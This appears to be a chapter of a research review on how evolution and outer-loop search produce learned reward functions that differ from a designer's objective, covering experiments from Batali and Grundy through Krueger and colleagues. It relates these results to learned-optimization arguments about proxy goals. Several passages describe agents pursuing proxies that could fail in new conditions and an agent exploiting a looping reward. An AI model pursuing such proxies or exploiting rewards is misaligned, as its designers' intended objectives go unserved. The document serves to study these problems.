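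In one agent from small-world, the model network has a strong inborn bias to predict 1 as the first binary digit of a state. It therefore almost never predicts a state below 8, and it confuses state 0 with 8, 1 with 9, and so on. The two states in each pair have the same fitness in small-world, so the agent loses nothing by confusing them and has fewer states to learn about.

The agent's reinforcement network looks badly wrong unless it is read together with its model network. It assigns values of about 0.2 to states 8 and 12 and values close to zero to states 0 and 4, although all four have a fitness of +1. The agent still goes to states 0 and 4 because its model network represents them as state 8. In state 1, for example, it chooses the action that leads to state 4 because it expects to arrive at state 8.

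Batali and Grundy trace this to the early generations, when the reinforcement networks were nearly random. An accurate model did not help an agent with a bad standard, so selection favoured pairs of networks whose errors happened to produce good actions together. Later reinforcement networks had to work with distorted predictions, which removed the pressure on them to be accurate. An experimenter who examines an evolved standard may therefore misread it if they don't know how the rest of the agent represents the world.

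### When selection lets a standard drift

If shielding works as Ackley and Littman describe, evolved standards should be more accurate in agents that cannot rely on instinct. An experiment by Batali and Grundy tests this, although their aim was to separate learned from innate improvement. They gave newborn agents random action weights instead of inherited ones, so good behaviour had to come from learning.

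The result depended on the agent's design. In the design closest to Ackley and Littman's, the correlation between standard and fitness was about as high as before. In another design, a prediction network learns what value the reinforcement network will give the result of each action, and the agent favours the action with the highest predicted value. The standards in this design became more accurate when agents did not inherit their prediction weights. With inherited weights and 100 epochs of experience, the correlation barely rose above zero in count-flip and mod-inc. This design was also the best of the three at evolving good behaviour without any learning, reaching a fitness of 0.771 in count-flip. So selection improved the standard least in agents that could do well by instinct, as would be expected from shielding.

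When agents of this second design had inherited weights and a longer learning period of 500 epochs, the correlation became positive in all three worlds. More training gives the standard more influence over behaviour, so selection to correct it is stronger. But these agents were still no fitter than their counterparts without learning in mod-inc or in count-flip, where they reached only 0.616.

If a standard stays accurate for long, selection must be maintaining it, because mutation would otherwise quickly ruin it. In Batali and Grundy's simulations, about three quarters of offspring have random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.5 added to their weights. Without selection, a weight would typically drift by 2.5, the furthest a starting weight could be from zero, within about 33 generations. But in small-world, agents of the first design had a correlation of 0.6 by generation 50 and just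 over 0.7 by generation 200. Their inborn behaviour improved over the same period, but this partial assimilation was not enough to let the standard drift.

That result is compatible with the extinction in Ackley and Littman's simulation. Shielding requires instincts good enough to make learning nearly redundant, and Batali and Grundy's agents still gained a lot from learning after 200 generations. The earlier experiments on the Baldwin effect showed that selection in a stable world favors such instincts when having to learn puts agents at a disadvantage. Agents need an accurate standard to guide their learning at first, but selection gradually removes that need. *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* reports such a shift in the second design. By generation 400, agents in small-world performed better at birth than their ancestors in generation 20 had after 100 epochs of learning.

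In 1993, Nolfi and Parisi introduced agents that teach themselves. Some units of the agent's network produce target values, and learning brings the outputs of the units that control movement closer to those values. Evolution determines the starting weights of both groups. Batali and Grundy describe the resulting teaching signals as unpredictable but useful, and report that here too learned behaviour gradually became innate. A changing world should slow this process. In a later experiment, Nolfi and Parisi had robots search for a target they could not see, in surroundings that switched between light and dark from one generation to the next. The robots benefited greatly from combining evolution with learning.

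Agents do not always rely more on an internal signal when it is more accurate. In 1991 Todd and Miller evolved creatures with only three network nodes. These creatures came to detect features of their environment that correlated with fitness. Batali and Grundy report that the creatures' use of their internal reinforcement had a U-shaped relationship with its accuracy.

Drift and distortion both produce an inner objective that differs from fitness, but the results of distortion are easier to predict. The liking for even numbers appeared in two agents with different designs because small-world made it useful and easy to encode. Someone who knew that world's fitness function could have guessed it in advance. When good instincts already produce fit behavior, selection doesn't constrain the standard an agent uses to judge its actions, so the standard can drift, and two populations with the same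 history of selection could end up with opposite standards.

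## Why the best reward for an agent can differ from its designer's objective

Batali and Grundy suspected that a distorted standard served their agents better than the true fitness function would, but they never compared the two. Singh, Lewis and Barto ran such a comparison in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They gave one learning algorithm thousands of different reward functions, including some that rewarded fitness directly, and measured how much fitness the learner achieved with each.

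### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues start from a particular agent $A$, meaning a learning algorithm together with its settings and whatever it can sense and remember. $R_A$ is the set of reward functions this agent could use. With reward function $r$ in environment $e$, the agent lives through a history $\tau$, which receives the fitness score $F(\tau)$. The optimal reward is the one with the highest average score:

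$$r_A^*=\arg\max_{r\in R_A}\;\mathbb{E}_{e\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\langle A(r),e\rangle}\big[F(\tau)\big].$$

The first average is over environments and the second is over chance events within a lifetime. Only the reward function passes from one lifetime to the next, so every agent has to learn its surroundings from scratch.

The formula for the optimal reward includes the agent itself, because a reward function helps only if the agent learns well from it. Two agents in the same worlds with the same fitness function can therefore have different optimal rewards.

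One candidate is the fitness-based reward, which gives the agent reward for each unit of fitness at the moment it earns it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the optimal reward can never do worse than this one if $R_A$ includes it. This follows from the definition, but finding out whether another reward does strictly better takes experiments.

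### Thirst as a useful proxy

In the Hungry-Thirsty world, walls with gaps divide a 6-by-6 grid into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and their positions change only between lifetimes. Eating keeps the agent fed for one step and adds one unit of fitness, while drinking adds none. But the agent cannot eat when thirsty, and after each drink it has a 0.1 chance per step of becoming thirsty again.

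The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, which brings reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma=0.99$ makes later rewards count slightly less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random action.

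Singh and colleagues let the reward depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. They tried 3,240 combinations of values between −1 and 1 over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. This was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Fed | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry almost all the time, so the top row matters most. The two values in that row differ by 0.04, which is the penalty for being thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. With some other reward functions, the agent was thirsty far less often, but it spent so much effort on drinking that it ate too little.

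The thirst penalty helps because drinking then improves the agent's reward immediately. If only food is rewarding, Q-learning assigns no value to drinking until the value of food has spread back, one step at a time, along the whole route from the water. Thirst also interrupts many of these journeys. On a ten-step route, the chance of arriving before thirst returns is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

The agent has no way to pursue the reward of 1.0 for being fed and thirsty. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, so the combination occurs only when thirst happens to return on the step of a meal, about one meal in ten. A reader of the printed reward function could easily take this value to mean that thirst is one of the agent's goals.

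*Risks from Learned Optimization* argues that proxies are likely, partly because agents have difficulty working out distant consequences. In Hungry-Thirsty, that difficulty is enough to favor a proxy even without a shortage of genetic information. The candidate rewards included the fitness-based one, which was simpler than the proxy because it ignores thirst. An exhaustive search still selected the proxy because this agent learned better from it.

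Even when two rewards express the same goal, an agent can learn very differently from them. Agents that received zero reward for every hungry step did far worse than agents that received a small negative one. Singh and colleagues think this is because the agent's value estimates start near zero, so a negative reward makes actions it has tried look worse than untried ones, which pushes it to explore.

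### Opening boxes before there is food in them

The Boxes world uses the same grid, with a box in each of two corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat on the next step or the food escapes. An open box has a 0.1 chance of closing at each step. Only eating adds fitness.

Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions under two conditions. In one, boxes contained food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, a life lasted 20,000 steps and food appeared only in the second half. The follow-up by Singh and colleagues gives the winners in full:

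| Situation | Best reward, food throughout | Best reward, food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

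Under both winning rewards, a hungry agent is rewarded more for having just opened a box than for being in any other hungry state. When food came late, agents with the winning reward spent the first 10,000 steps learning to find and open empty boxes. They gathered food at a nearly constant rate as soon as it appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

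The search scored each reward function over whole lifetimes, including the half with food, so the benefit of opening boxes influenced the choice. The experiment therefore doesn't show a liking for boxes evolving before food existed, even though the agents opened boxes before food appeared. The search was also exhaustive, with no evolving population.

The winning reward also made agents run back and forth between the two boxes and eat from both, while agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box until it closed. Running was better because Singh and colleagues had set the closing probability so that the average trip took less time than a box took to close.

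Rewards based on thirst or box-opening differ in form from the designer's objective, and they raise fitness. They support the second premise of the evolution analogy, that a learner's objective differs from the outer one, but they do not show that selection failed to produce what it selected for. They also do not support the third premise, that the difference does harm in new conditions, because Singh and colleagues never moved the agents to a changed world. The printed rewards do allow predictions. For example, if the food never came, an agent with the second reward in the table would keep opening empty boxes all its life, which would do it no harm unless opening boxes became dangerous.

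### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, explains when a different reward can help. He replaces evolution with a human designer, whose own reward function $R_O$ plays the role of fitness. The designer has to choose the agent's reward function from a set that includes $R_O$. In practice the designer also has limited computing power, so only some agents are possible. Let $J$ be the expected score by the designer's standard. Then

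$$J_{\text{limited}}(R_O)\;\le\;J_{\text{limited}}(R^*)\;\le\;J_{\text{unlimited}}(R_O)\;=\;J_{\text{unlimited}}(R^*).$$

Each term refers to the best agent of its kind, and $R^*$ is the best reward function for that kind. The first inequality holds because $R_O$ is one of the candidates for $R^*$. The final equality holds because the unlimited designer can choose any way of acting. The best agent that pursues $R_O$ already acts as well as possible, so no other reward can improve on it.

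This follows almost directly from the definitions. It assumes that the designer knows what to score, that the search finds the best candidate, and that the agent will operate in the environments used for scoring. The formula doesn't guarantee that a limited agent does any better with a different reward, so Sorg tested this in small worlds.

In the first test, a bird forages in a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird sees the worm and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. The designer counts only worms eaten. Sorg let the bird's reward combine eating with a novelty bonus of $1-1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation.

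If the bird doesn't plan, it acts randomly and no reward can help it. If it plans eight or more steps ahead, it can always foresee a meal, and the designer's own reward is as good as any. Between these depths, the novelty bonus improved performance considerably, at some depths by at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

In the second test, the bird could see the worm only when standing on it. This bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but its model of the world didn't include a record of where it had already looked.

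| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 0.009 |
| Random movement | 6.0 |
| Best reward found | 74.5 |
| Unlimited agent that tracks where the worm could be | 115.3 |

The bird whose reward matched its designer's objective did far worse than one that moved at random. After finding a worm in one place, it kept expecting worms there and got stuck. The best reward gave novelty almost seven times the weight of eating, and it closed about two thirds of the gap to the unlimited agent. More planning would not have helped the bird with the designer's reward, because its model was bad.

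A distortion that faded as the agent learned might be harmless, but it would not be enough in these worlds. Singh and colleagues point out that a liking for boxes has to last until the food arrives, and that a bird that cannot see the worm has to keep exploring all its life. The potential-based shaping rewards that Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999 are an example of additions to a reward function that fade. They can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best in the end. Wiewiora later showed that they are equivalent to starting the learner with different value estimates, which experience gradually overwrites.

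### What happens as learners become more capable

Sorg's argument gives some reason for optimism, because if distorted rewards only make up for a learner's limits, better learners need less distortion and selection should favour it less. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels go further in a passage that Singh and colleagues quote, arguing that for someone who fully understands the world, a wish for as many descendants as possible "does strictly better than one that puts weight on intermediate actions" such as eating and sex.

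A pessimistic reading is also possible, because selection fits the reward to the learner as it is at the time. If the learner then improves faster than selection can revise its reward, it keeps the correction for its old limitations and pursues that reward more effectively. Sorg takes an example from Samuelson and Swinkels, who note that many people stay afraid of a snake after learning that it is harmless. The fear made up for our ancestors' poor ability to tell snakes apart.

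Even for a perfect learner, the equality in Sorg's formula means only that no other reward does better than the designer's. A proxy does equally well if it leads to the same behaviour in the environments used for scoring. The strict advantage that Samuelson and Swinkels describe exists only if the proxy leads to worse behaviour in at least one environment where selection takes place.

Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world supports both readings. The designer values a fish at 1.0 and a worm at 0.04. Worms are easy to get because the agent can stay where they are and eat. To catch a fish, the agent must carry a worm across the grid to the pond without eating it. Sorg searched for the best reward separately for lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

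An agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. In lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it could learn this but would have too little time left to benefit. The best reward for these lifetimes makes worms very attractive and fish very unpleasant, the reverse of the designer's preferences. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward favours fish and strongly punishes eating worms, which stops the agent from eating its bait. Agents with the designer's reward, adjusted only by a constant, needed lifetimes of about 40,000 steps to benefit from fishing.

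So when the search can choose again for a longer life, the agent's preference for fish over worms returns, as the optimistic reading predicts. But an agent might live longer while keeping the reward chosen for 25,000 steps. Sorg compared this reward with the one chosen for 26,000 steps. The agent with the 25,000-step reward quickly settled on eating worms, while the agent with the 26,000-step reward learned to fish and had overtaken it by step 26,000. After that, the first agent would fall further behind the longer it lived, because its reward punishes the behaviour that would now serve its designer best. Its goal would fail in an unchanged world, only because it had more time to learn and use what it had learned.

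The two readings therefore make different assumptions about timing. The optimistic one requires the outer loop to keep revising the reward as the learner improves, in conditions where keeping the old reward hurts performance. Sorg developed a method, policy gradient for reward design, that revises an agent's reward function during its life by repeatedly adjusting it in the direction that increases the designer's reward. In several environments, agents that used this method did better than agents that used the designer's reward as their own. An agent using the method could in principle correct an outdated liking, as long as it kept receiving the designer's reward.

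### Searching larger sets of rewards

Trying every candidate works when a reward function consists of a few numbers, but animals have far more complicated motivations. Searching a larger set of reward functions could eliminate proxies by finding a reward closer to fitness, or it could produce stranger proxies.

Genetic programming evolves small computer programs by altering and recombining the best ones. Niekum (2010) used it to evolve reward programs for Hungry-Thirsty in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. With the same two inputs, hunger and thirst, evolution found a better reward than the exhaustive search had, because it could choose values between those on the original list. With the agent's position added as an input, progress was slower until about the tenth generation, but the final reward was slightly better still. Adding two or four inputs of random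 numbers hardly slowed the search. These early results cover only one family of worlds, so they show that evolution can ignore useless inputs, but not how inputs that are useful only in the worlds where selection happens affect the evolved rewards.

In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) calculated how each reward value affected fitness by tracing its influence back through an entire lifetime. Starting from random values, their method came close to the best reward that the exhaustive search found for Hungry-Thirsty. It took just over 100 lifetimes, and minutes rather than hours.

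They also tested using the best possible value function as the reward, so that the reward for each situation equaled the future fitness expected from it. In a three-room grid, this did worse than random negative rewards because the agent found a loop of rewarding states away from the goal and stayed in it. The value function ranked the situations correctly, but the agent could collect the same reward again and again, so a signal can contain accurate information about fitness and still make a terrible goal. Ackley and Littman's agents avoid this trap because they learn from changes in their evaluation, which add up to zero around any loop. A reward that combined fitness with changes in value also worked well for Dabney and Barto.

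Rewards can also change with an agent's age. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, evolved schedules for three extra rewards: for having any effect on the world, for novelty, and for being close to the goal. Each schedule had five adjustable points per reward, or 15 numbers in total. The reward for completing the task stayed at full strength. In both test worlds, the agent had to find a key and unlock a door. Fitness was the task reward after training.

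| Source of the schedule | Score, first world | Score, second world |
|---|---|---|
| L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| Differential evolution | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |

The names in the first four rows are evolutionary algorithms, and the scores are averages over ten training runs with different random starts. The improvements are uncertain. If the runs are independent, the best schedule in the first world beats the task reward by about one and a half standard errors, and the best in the second world beats it by less than one. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba omitted significance tests because ten runs might be too few to detect effects of this size.

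The failures in the second world are clearer. Evolution scored each schedule on a single random start, and agents using the schedules from two of the algorithms then scored zero in seven of the ten test runs. Evolution had selected these schedules under such narrow conditions that a new random start was enough to make them fail.

These agents may have pursued the extra rewards at the expense of the task. Each extra reward was multiplied by 0.003 and by a weight of up to about 10, so the reward for having an effect could exceed the largest possible task reward after 34 steps. Completing the task also ended the episode and cut off any further extra reward. But without a record of what the failed agents did, we can't tell whether they pursued the extra rewards instead of the task or never learned the task.

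### Moving a reward to another world or another learner

Sorg tested whether a reward chosen for one world still works in another. In his Dark Room world, the agent cannot tell two places in a dark room apart. If it is rewarded only for eating worms, it keeps walking in and out of the room on the same side. In Windy World, a fan blows the agent away from the worm, and the agent's model cannot represent the connection between the wind and the worm's position. For both worlds, Sorg searched for the best mix of a reward for eating, a small bonus for exploring and a penalty for being in places that the agent's model predicts poorly.

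| Reward function | Worms per 1,000 steps, Dark Room | Worms per 1,000 steps, Windy World |
|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best for Dark Room | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| Best for Windy World | 89.6 | 80.6 |

Swapping the rewards made almost no difference. The penalty depends on the agent's own model errors, which cause it problems in both worlds, so the proxy still promotes eating. But the designer's objective was still for the agent to eat worms after the swap, and both worlds had a safe detour to them. A harder test would put the worms where the agent's model is worst, because the same penalty might then keep a competent agent away from its food.

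Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used a much more flexible reward function, a recurrent neural network that reads the agent's whole history, including every task reward so far. Each agent starts with a random policy and learns only from the network's output. The outer loop adjusts the network by meta-gradients to increase the total task reward over the agent's lifetime of many episodes. Meta-gradients usually leave out slow effects, and a learned estimate of the reward still to come partly makes up for this omission.

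In one grid world, agents looked for an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward made agents visit new places until they found the goal and then return to it without exploring further. Standard novelty bonuses kept drawing agents away after they found it. In another grid world, agents needed a key to open any box. Agents with the learned reward picked up the key, while agents trained directly on the task reward never learned to open a box.

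In a third environment, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for the object that was still better. This made the agent less committed to its current habit, so it adapted faster. During those episodes the learned reward opposed the task reward, but it increased the total task reward over the agent's lifetime.

Zheng and colleagues then changed the learner by reversing its controls (left became right and up became down), adding diagonal moves, or replacing its learning algorithm with Q-learning. The learned reward still trained new agents successfully in all three cases. The researchers also compared the learned reward with two methods that pass on a policy instead. One of these, a recurrent network trained to adapt over a whole lifetime, did better than the learned reward under the original conditions, but both policy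 methods did poorly with reversed controls.

Reversing an agent's controls is much like turning the berry forager's vision upside down. An agent that inherits behaviour has a competence failure, while one that inherits a reward can relearn how to move and keep pursuing the same thing. Zheng and colleagues count this as an advantage of rewards, and it is one as long as the task stays the same. But a reward that no longer serves the task would carry over to a new body or learning algorithm just as easily.

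Their experiments never changed the task in a way that would make the learned reward counterproductive. A world with three objects, A, B and C, suggests a change that could. In every lifetime of training, A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward encouraged agents to try A and C and then return to whichever was worth more, and it always discouraged visits to B. If B became valuable, the reward network might adjust once an agent touched it, because the network takes task rewards as input. But an agent trained to avoid B would be unlikely to touch it.

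## Rewards that evolve in populations of interacting agents

Singh and colleagues could search for an optimal reward because they tried every candidate in the same worlds. In a population, the target moves. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, describe the world that agent $i$ faces as

$$E^i=p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,\pi^{-i}).$$

This is the probability of each next situation, given the current situation, the agent's own action and $\pi^{-i}$, the policies of all the other agents. If the others never change, $E^i$ stays the same and the agent has an optimal reward in the usual sense. If they learn or evolve, $E^i$ changes with them. A reward that used to increase an agent's fitness can then stop doing so, even though the terrain and the rules are the same. As with shielding, the change in conditions comes from within the population.

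The outer objective may not be a formula either, but simply survival and reproduction, as in Ackley and Littman's world.

### Fear and company among prey

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, let prey and predators evolve their rewards together. The simulation extends their 2024 paper *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, which studied how rewards for food and movement evolve. Each agent inherits four weights, which determine its reward at every step:

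$$r=w_{\text{eat}}\,n+0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\frac{\lVert f\rVert}{F}+0.1\,w_{\text{prey}}\,s_{\text{prey}}+0.1\,w_{\text{pred}}\,s_{\text{pred}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of items the agent has just eaten, and $\lVert f\rVert/F$ is the force of its movement as a share of the maximum. The signals $s_{\text{prey}}$ and $s_{\text{pred}}$ rise from 0 to 1 as the nearest visible prey or predator gets closer. The weights start near zero. Children inherit only these weights, with random changes, so every newborn starts with a random neural network and learns all its behaviour by reinforcement.

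Prey gain one unit of energy per food item, and predators gain 60% of the energy of the prey they eat. Staying alive and moving both use energy. An agent dies when its energy runs out, and may die earlier if it is old or weak. Prey need roughly 20 to 30 units to reproduce, and predators about 250. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times with different random seeds, for 10.24 million steps each time, which produced 473 to 501 generations of prey and 47 to 59 of predators.

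Eating became rewarding for both species in all five runs. Prey also came to like moving, although it uses energy, presumably because it leads them to food. In three runs most prey evolved fear, meaning a negative weight for seeing predators. In the other two, most prey found the sight of predators rewarding and also strongly liked the company of other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups had made it less necessary for each animal to avoid predators. These two runs suggest that prey can survive without an innate fear, although Kanagawa and Doya argue at the outset that prey need one because no animal can learn from its own death.

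Predators usually evolved a liking for the sight of prey, but the reward weight for seeing prey stayed near zero in the two runs where prey liked predators. Kanagawa and Doya think these predators had less need to seek out prey because the prey came to them.

Both kinds of prey could coexist. In the first run, the prey's family tree split after about five million steps. One lineage mostly liked seeing predators and stayed in larger groups. The other mostly feared predators, and its members were more often alone and turned away more sharply when a predator came near. The fearful lineage became the larger one between eight and nine million steps. The other runs also contained both kinds of prey, in different proportions.

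Some of this variety may be due to chance. A child's weights typically differ from its parent's by a few tenths of a unit, but occasionally by much more. By a rough calculation from these settings, a weight under no selection would end up about 20 units from zero after 490 generations. Many of the prey in the first run had a weight between −40 and 0 for seeing predators. Neither the size of that weight nor a three-to-two split between runs proves that selection favoured fear.

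Comparisons between worlds are somewhat better evidence. When Kanagawa and Doya gave predators wider mouths, which made hunting easier, prey evolved more fear, a greater liking for company and a weaker liking for food. When food was more plentiful, most prey liked the sight of predators. When it was scarce, more of them disliked company, perhaps because foraging alone mattered more than safety in numbers. But the results for plentiful food come from only 5 of 13 runs, because populations often went extinct.

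### Predators that dislike eating and prey that like pitfalls

Predators with the widest mouths evolved a negative weight for eating, so eating lowered their reward even though it was the only thing that kept them alive. They could still feed because a predator eats any prey its mouth touches, and one that follows other predators or moves around a lot will run into prey.

Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this dislike kept predators from hunting their prey to collapse. In a sixth run, predators with high weights for eating and for seeing prey died out after the prey population crashed. Kanagawa and Doya left this run out of the main results, which makes restraint look more common than it was. A benefit to the whole population also doesn't explain why restraint would spread within it, because a greedier predator should have more offspring than its neighbours for as long as the prey last. Alternatively,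 wide mouths may have made hunting so easy that a liking for food hardly mattered, and the weight drifted below zero. Drift would be strong with only about 22 predators alive at a time.

In a separate experiment, stationary pitfalls replaced the predators. An agent that touched one lost 10 units of energy, as much as it gained from ten food items. Two of the seven runs ended in extinction. In the other five, agents evolved to like the sight of pitfalls. Kanagawa and Doya noticed that food had collected around the pitfalls. New food appeared in random places, so agents had presumably eaten the safer items first. An agent with plenty of energy could survive three or four falls, although many agents died near the pitfalls.

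The sight of a pitfall had become a proxy for food, partly because of what the other agents ate. If food stopped collecting there, agents with this reward would still learn to approach pitfalls, which would be a goal failure. Kanagawa and Doya did not test this. They think pitfalls caused no fear because pitfalls don't hunt, rarely kill outright and never multiply, but the experiment changed all three at once, so their separate effects are unknown.

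### Selecting rewards that win games

Population-based training uses selection among learners as a practical training method. Many learners train in parallel, and the program periodically overwrites weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. The copies include what the strong learners have learned, so they inherit both $\theta$ and $\phi$, whereas Kanagawa and Doya's newborns inherited only reward weights.

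Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, used this method for Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry off each other's flags, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each of the 30 agents had an internal reward $\mathbf w$ that assigned a value to each of 13 game events $\rho$, such as picking up the enemy flag or tagging an opponent. The inner and outer loops maximized different quantities:

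$$J_{\text{inner}}=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf w(\rho_t)\Big],\qquad J_{\text{outer}}=P(\text{the agent's team wins}).$$

Agents rewarded only for the result of each game learned nothing, because they got only one signal for thousands of actions. Agents rewarded with the game's own points improved but levelled off below strong human players. Agents with evolved rewards did much better than strong humans. They also had a more elaborate memory and trained in a population instead of against themselves, so the rewards may account for only part of the difference.

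The rewards kept changing over 450,000 training games. The reward for picking up the enemy flag started large and later shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for an enemy capture doubled. Agents also defended their base more often towards the end. Sorg's Fish-or-Bait agent would do badly with a reward chosen for a shorter life, but selection could revise these agents' rewards as they and their opponents improved.

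The agents kept winning on new maps and with human teammates, but those games still rewarded the same events. Two professional game testers learned to beat them consistently on one fixed map by studying the agents' preferred routes, but won only 25% of the time on maps that changed every game. The agents' losses on the fixed map look more like a gap in competence than a wrong goal.

### Selecting rewards by the success of a group

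In Capture the Flag, teammates win or lose together. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) instead studies games in which individuals' interests conflict with their group's. In Cleanup, five players earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, and cleaning earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, so players who pick everything quickly end up with fewer.

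Each agent's total reward was its own points plus the output of a small evolved network, which received a running average of every player's recent points. Wang and colleagues evolved these networks in several ways:

| What evolves, and who plays together | Result |
|---|---|
| No reward network, random groups | Almost no points in Cleanup, about 400 per group in Harvest |
| Own reward network, random groups | No improvement in Cleanup, moderate improvement in Harvest |
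| No reward network, cooperators grouped together | No improvement |
| Own reward network, cooperators grouped together | Very high scores in both games |
| One reward network shared by the group, random groups | About equally high scores |

In the last case, the outer loop scored the shared network by the total points of all five players but still selected each player's policy by that player's own points. The network evolved for Cleanup was simple and roughly rewarded a player when others earned points. The one for Harvest was more complicated, possibly because players also had to notice when others were taking too much.

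Whether these agents have the "wrong" objective depends on whose success counts as the outer objective. A player that cleans the water gives up its own points, so its reward looks distorted if the objective is individual success, but it matches the group's total quite closely, and the outer loop selected rewards by that total. Anyone who cites human altruism as evidence that evolution failed to align people would first have to say what selection was favouring. The experiment is limited because agents could observe everyone's points perfectly, which made concern for others easy to evolve.

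### An outer loop that overrides short-sightedness

In these experiments, a richer inner reward helped agents achieve what the outer loop selected for. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave learners a narrow objective, then added an outer loop and tested whether the objective still governed the learners' behaviour.

Their agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did one step earlier:

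| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected before | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated before | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by half a unit but lowers the next step's reward by a full unit. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero so that the learning algorithm counted only the immediate reward, which should lead the agent to defect. Without an outer loop, the agent almost always learned to defect.

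They then added population-based training, which adjusted the learning rate and copied the agents with the highest current reward. Large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when copying was frequent. They had not changed the reward or instructed the learners to take the future into account.

Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The first is that selection after several steps can favour agents that are benefiting from their earlier cooperation. The second is a correlation that works even when copying happens after every step, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago and is therefore doing well. A different outer loop, which maximized the sum of rewards over an interval, produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, which supports the first mechanism. As evidence for the second, they showed that a short-sighted Q-learning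 agent with no outer loop could also learn to cooperate, which it did in 10 of 30 runs from a specially chosen starting point.

The policy in this game is a single number, so "pursuing" the future reward only describes its behaviour. Still, the result complicates the second premise of the evolution analogy. The learner's written objective differed from what selection favoured, but selection acted directly on behaviour and overrode the objective, so someone who read only the objective would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

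Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news service. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw were more likely to return. Population-based training made the system better at predicting clicks, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Among systems with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way changed their users more than equally accurate systems trained without it. Moving each learner to another copy of the world after every step largely removed the effect in the prisoner's dilemma, because a different learner then benefited from its cooperation, but this did not work in the news service.

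### A reward that counts copies of genes

Abrantes and colleagues skip the evolution of rewards and write down one that is meant to agree with fitness. If $k(g^i,g^j)$ is the share of genes that agents $i$ and $j$ have in common, agent $i$ receives at each step

$$r_t^i=\sum_{j\ \text{alive}}k(g^i,g^j).$$

When an agent dies, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that will exist afterwards, with later copies counting for less. An agent with this reward benefits from surviving, having offspring and helping relatives. Abrantes and colleagues claim that the reward is always aligned with fitness, meaning that maximizing it also maximizes fitness. They do not claim that it is optimal in Singh and colleagues' sense.

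They tested it in a grid world where agents gather food, reproduce by copying themselves and can attack their neighbours. At first the agents learned to attack everyone. As the population grew, they increasingly killed their own relatives, until they learned to spare them. In the last phase, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them. This shortened the average lifespan but increased the population, because the old agents' stored food went to agents that could still have offspring.

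These agents come close to acting for the sake of their genes, which critics of human "alignment" with evolution say people do not do. But each agent had information that animals lack, namely how closely its neighbours were related to it, the size of its family and the number of agents in the world. Abrantes and colleagues thus removed one of the obstacles by which *Risks from Learned Optimization* explains proxies, and the simulation supplied a reward that no animal could compute for itself. Even so, they used a version of this reward with more frequent feedback for the run in which they observed these phases.

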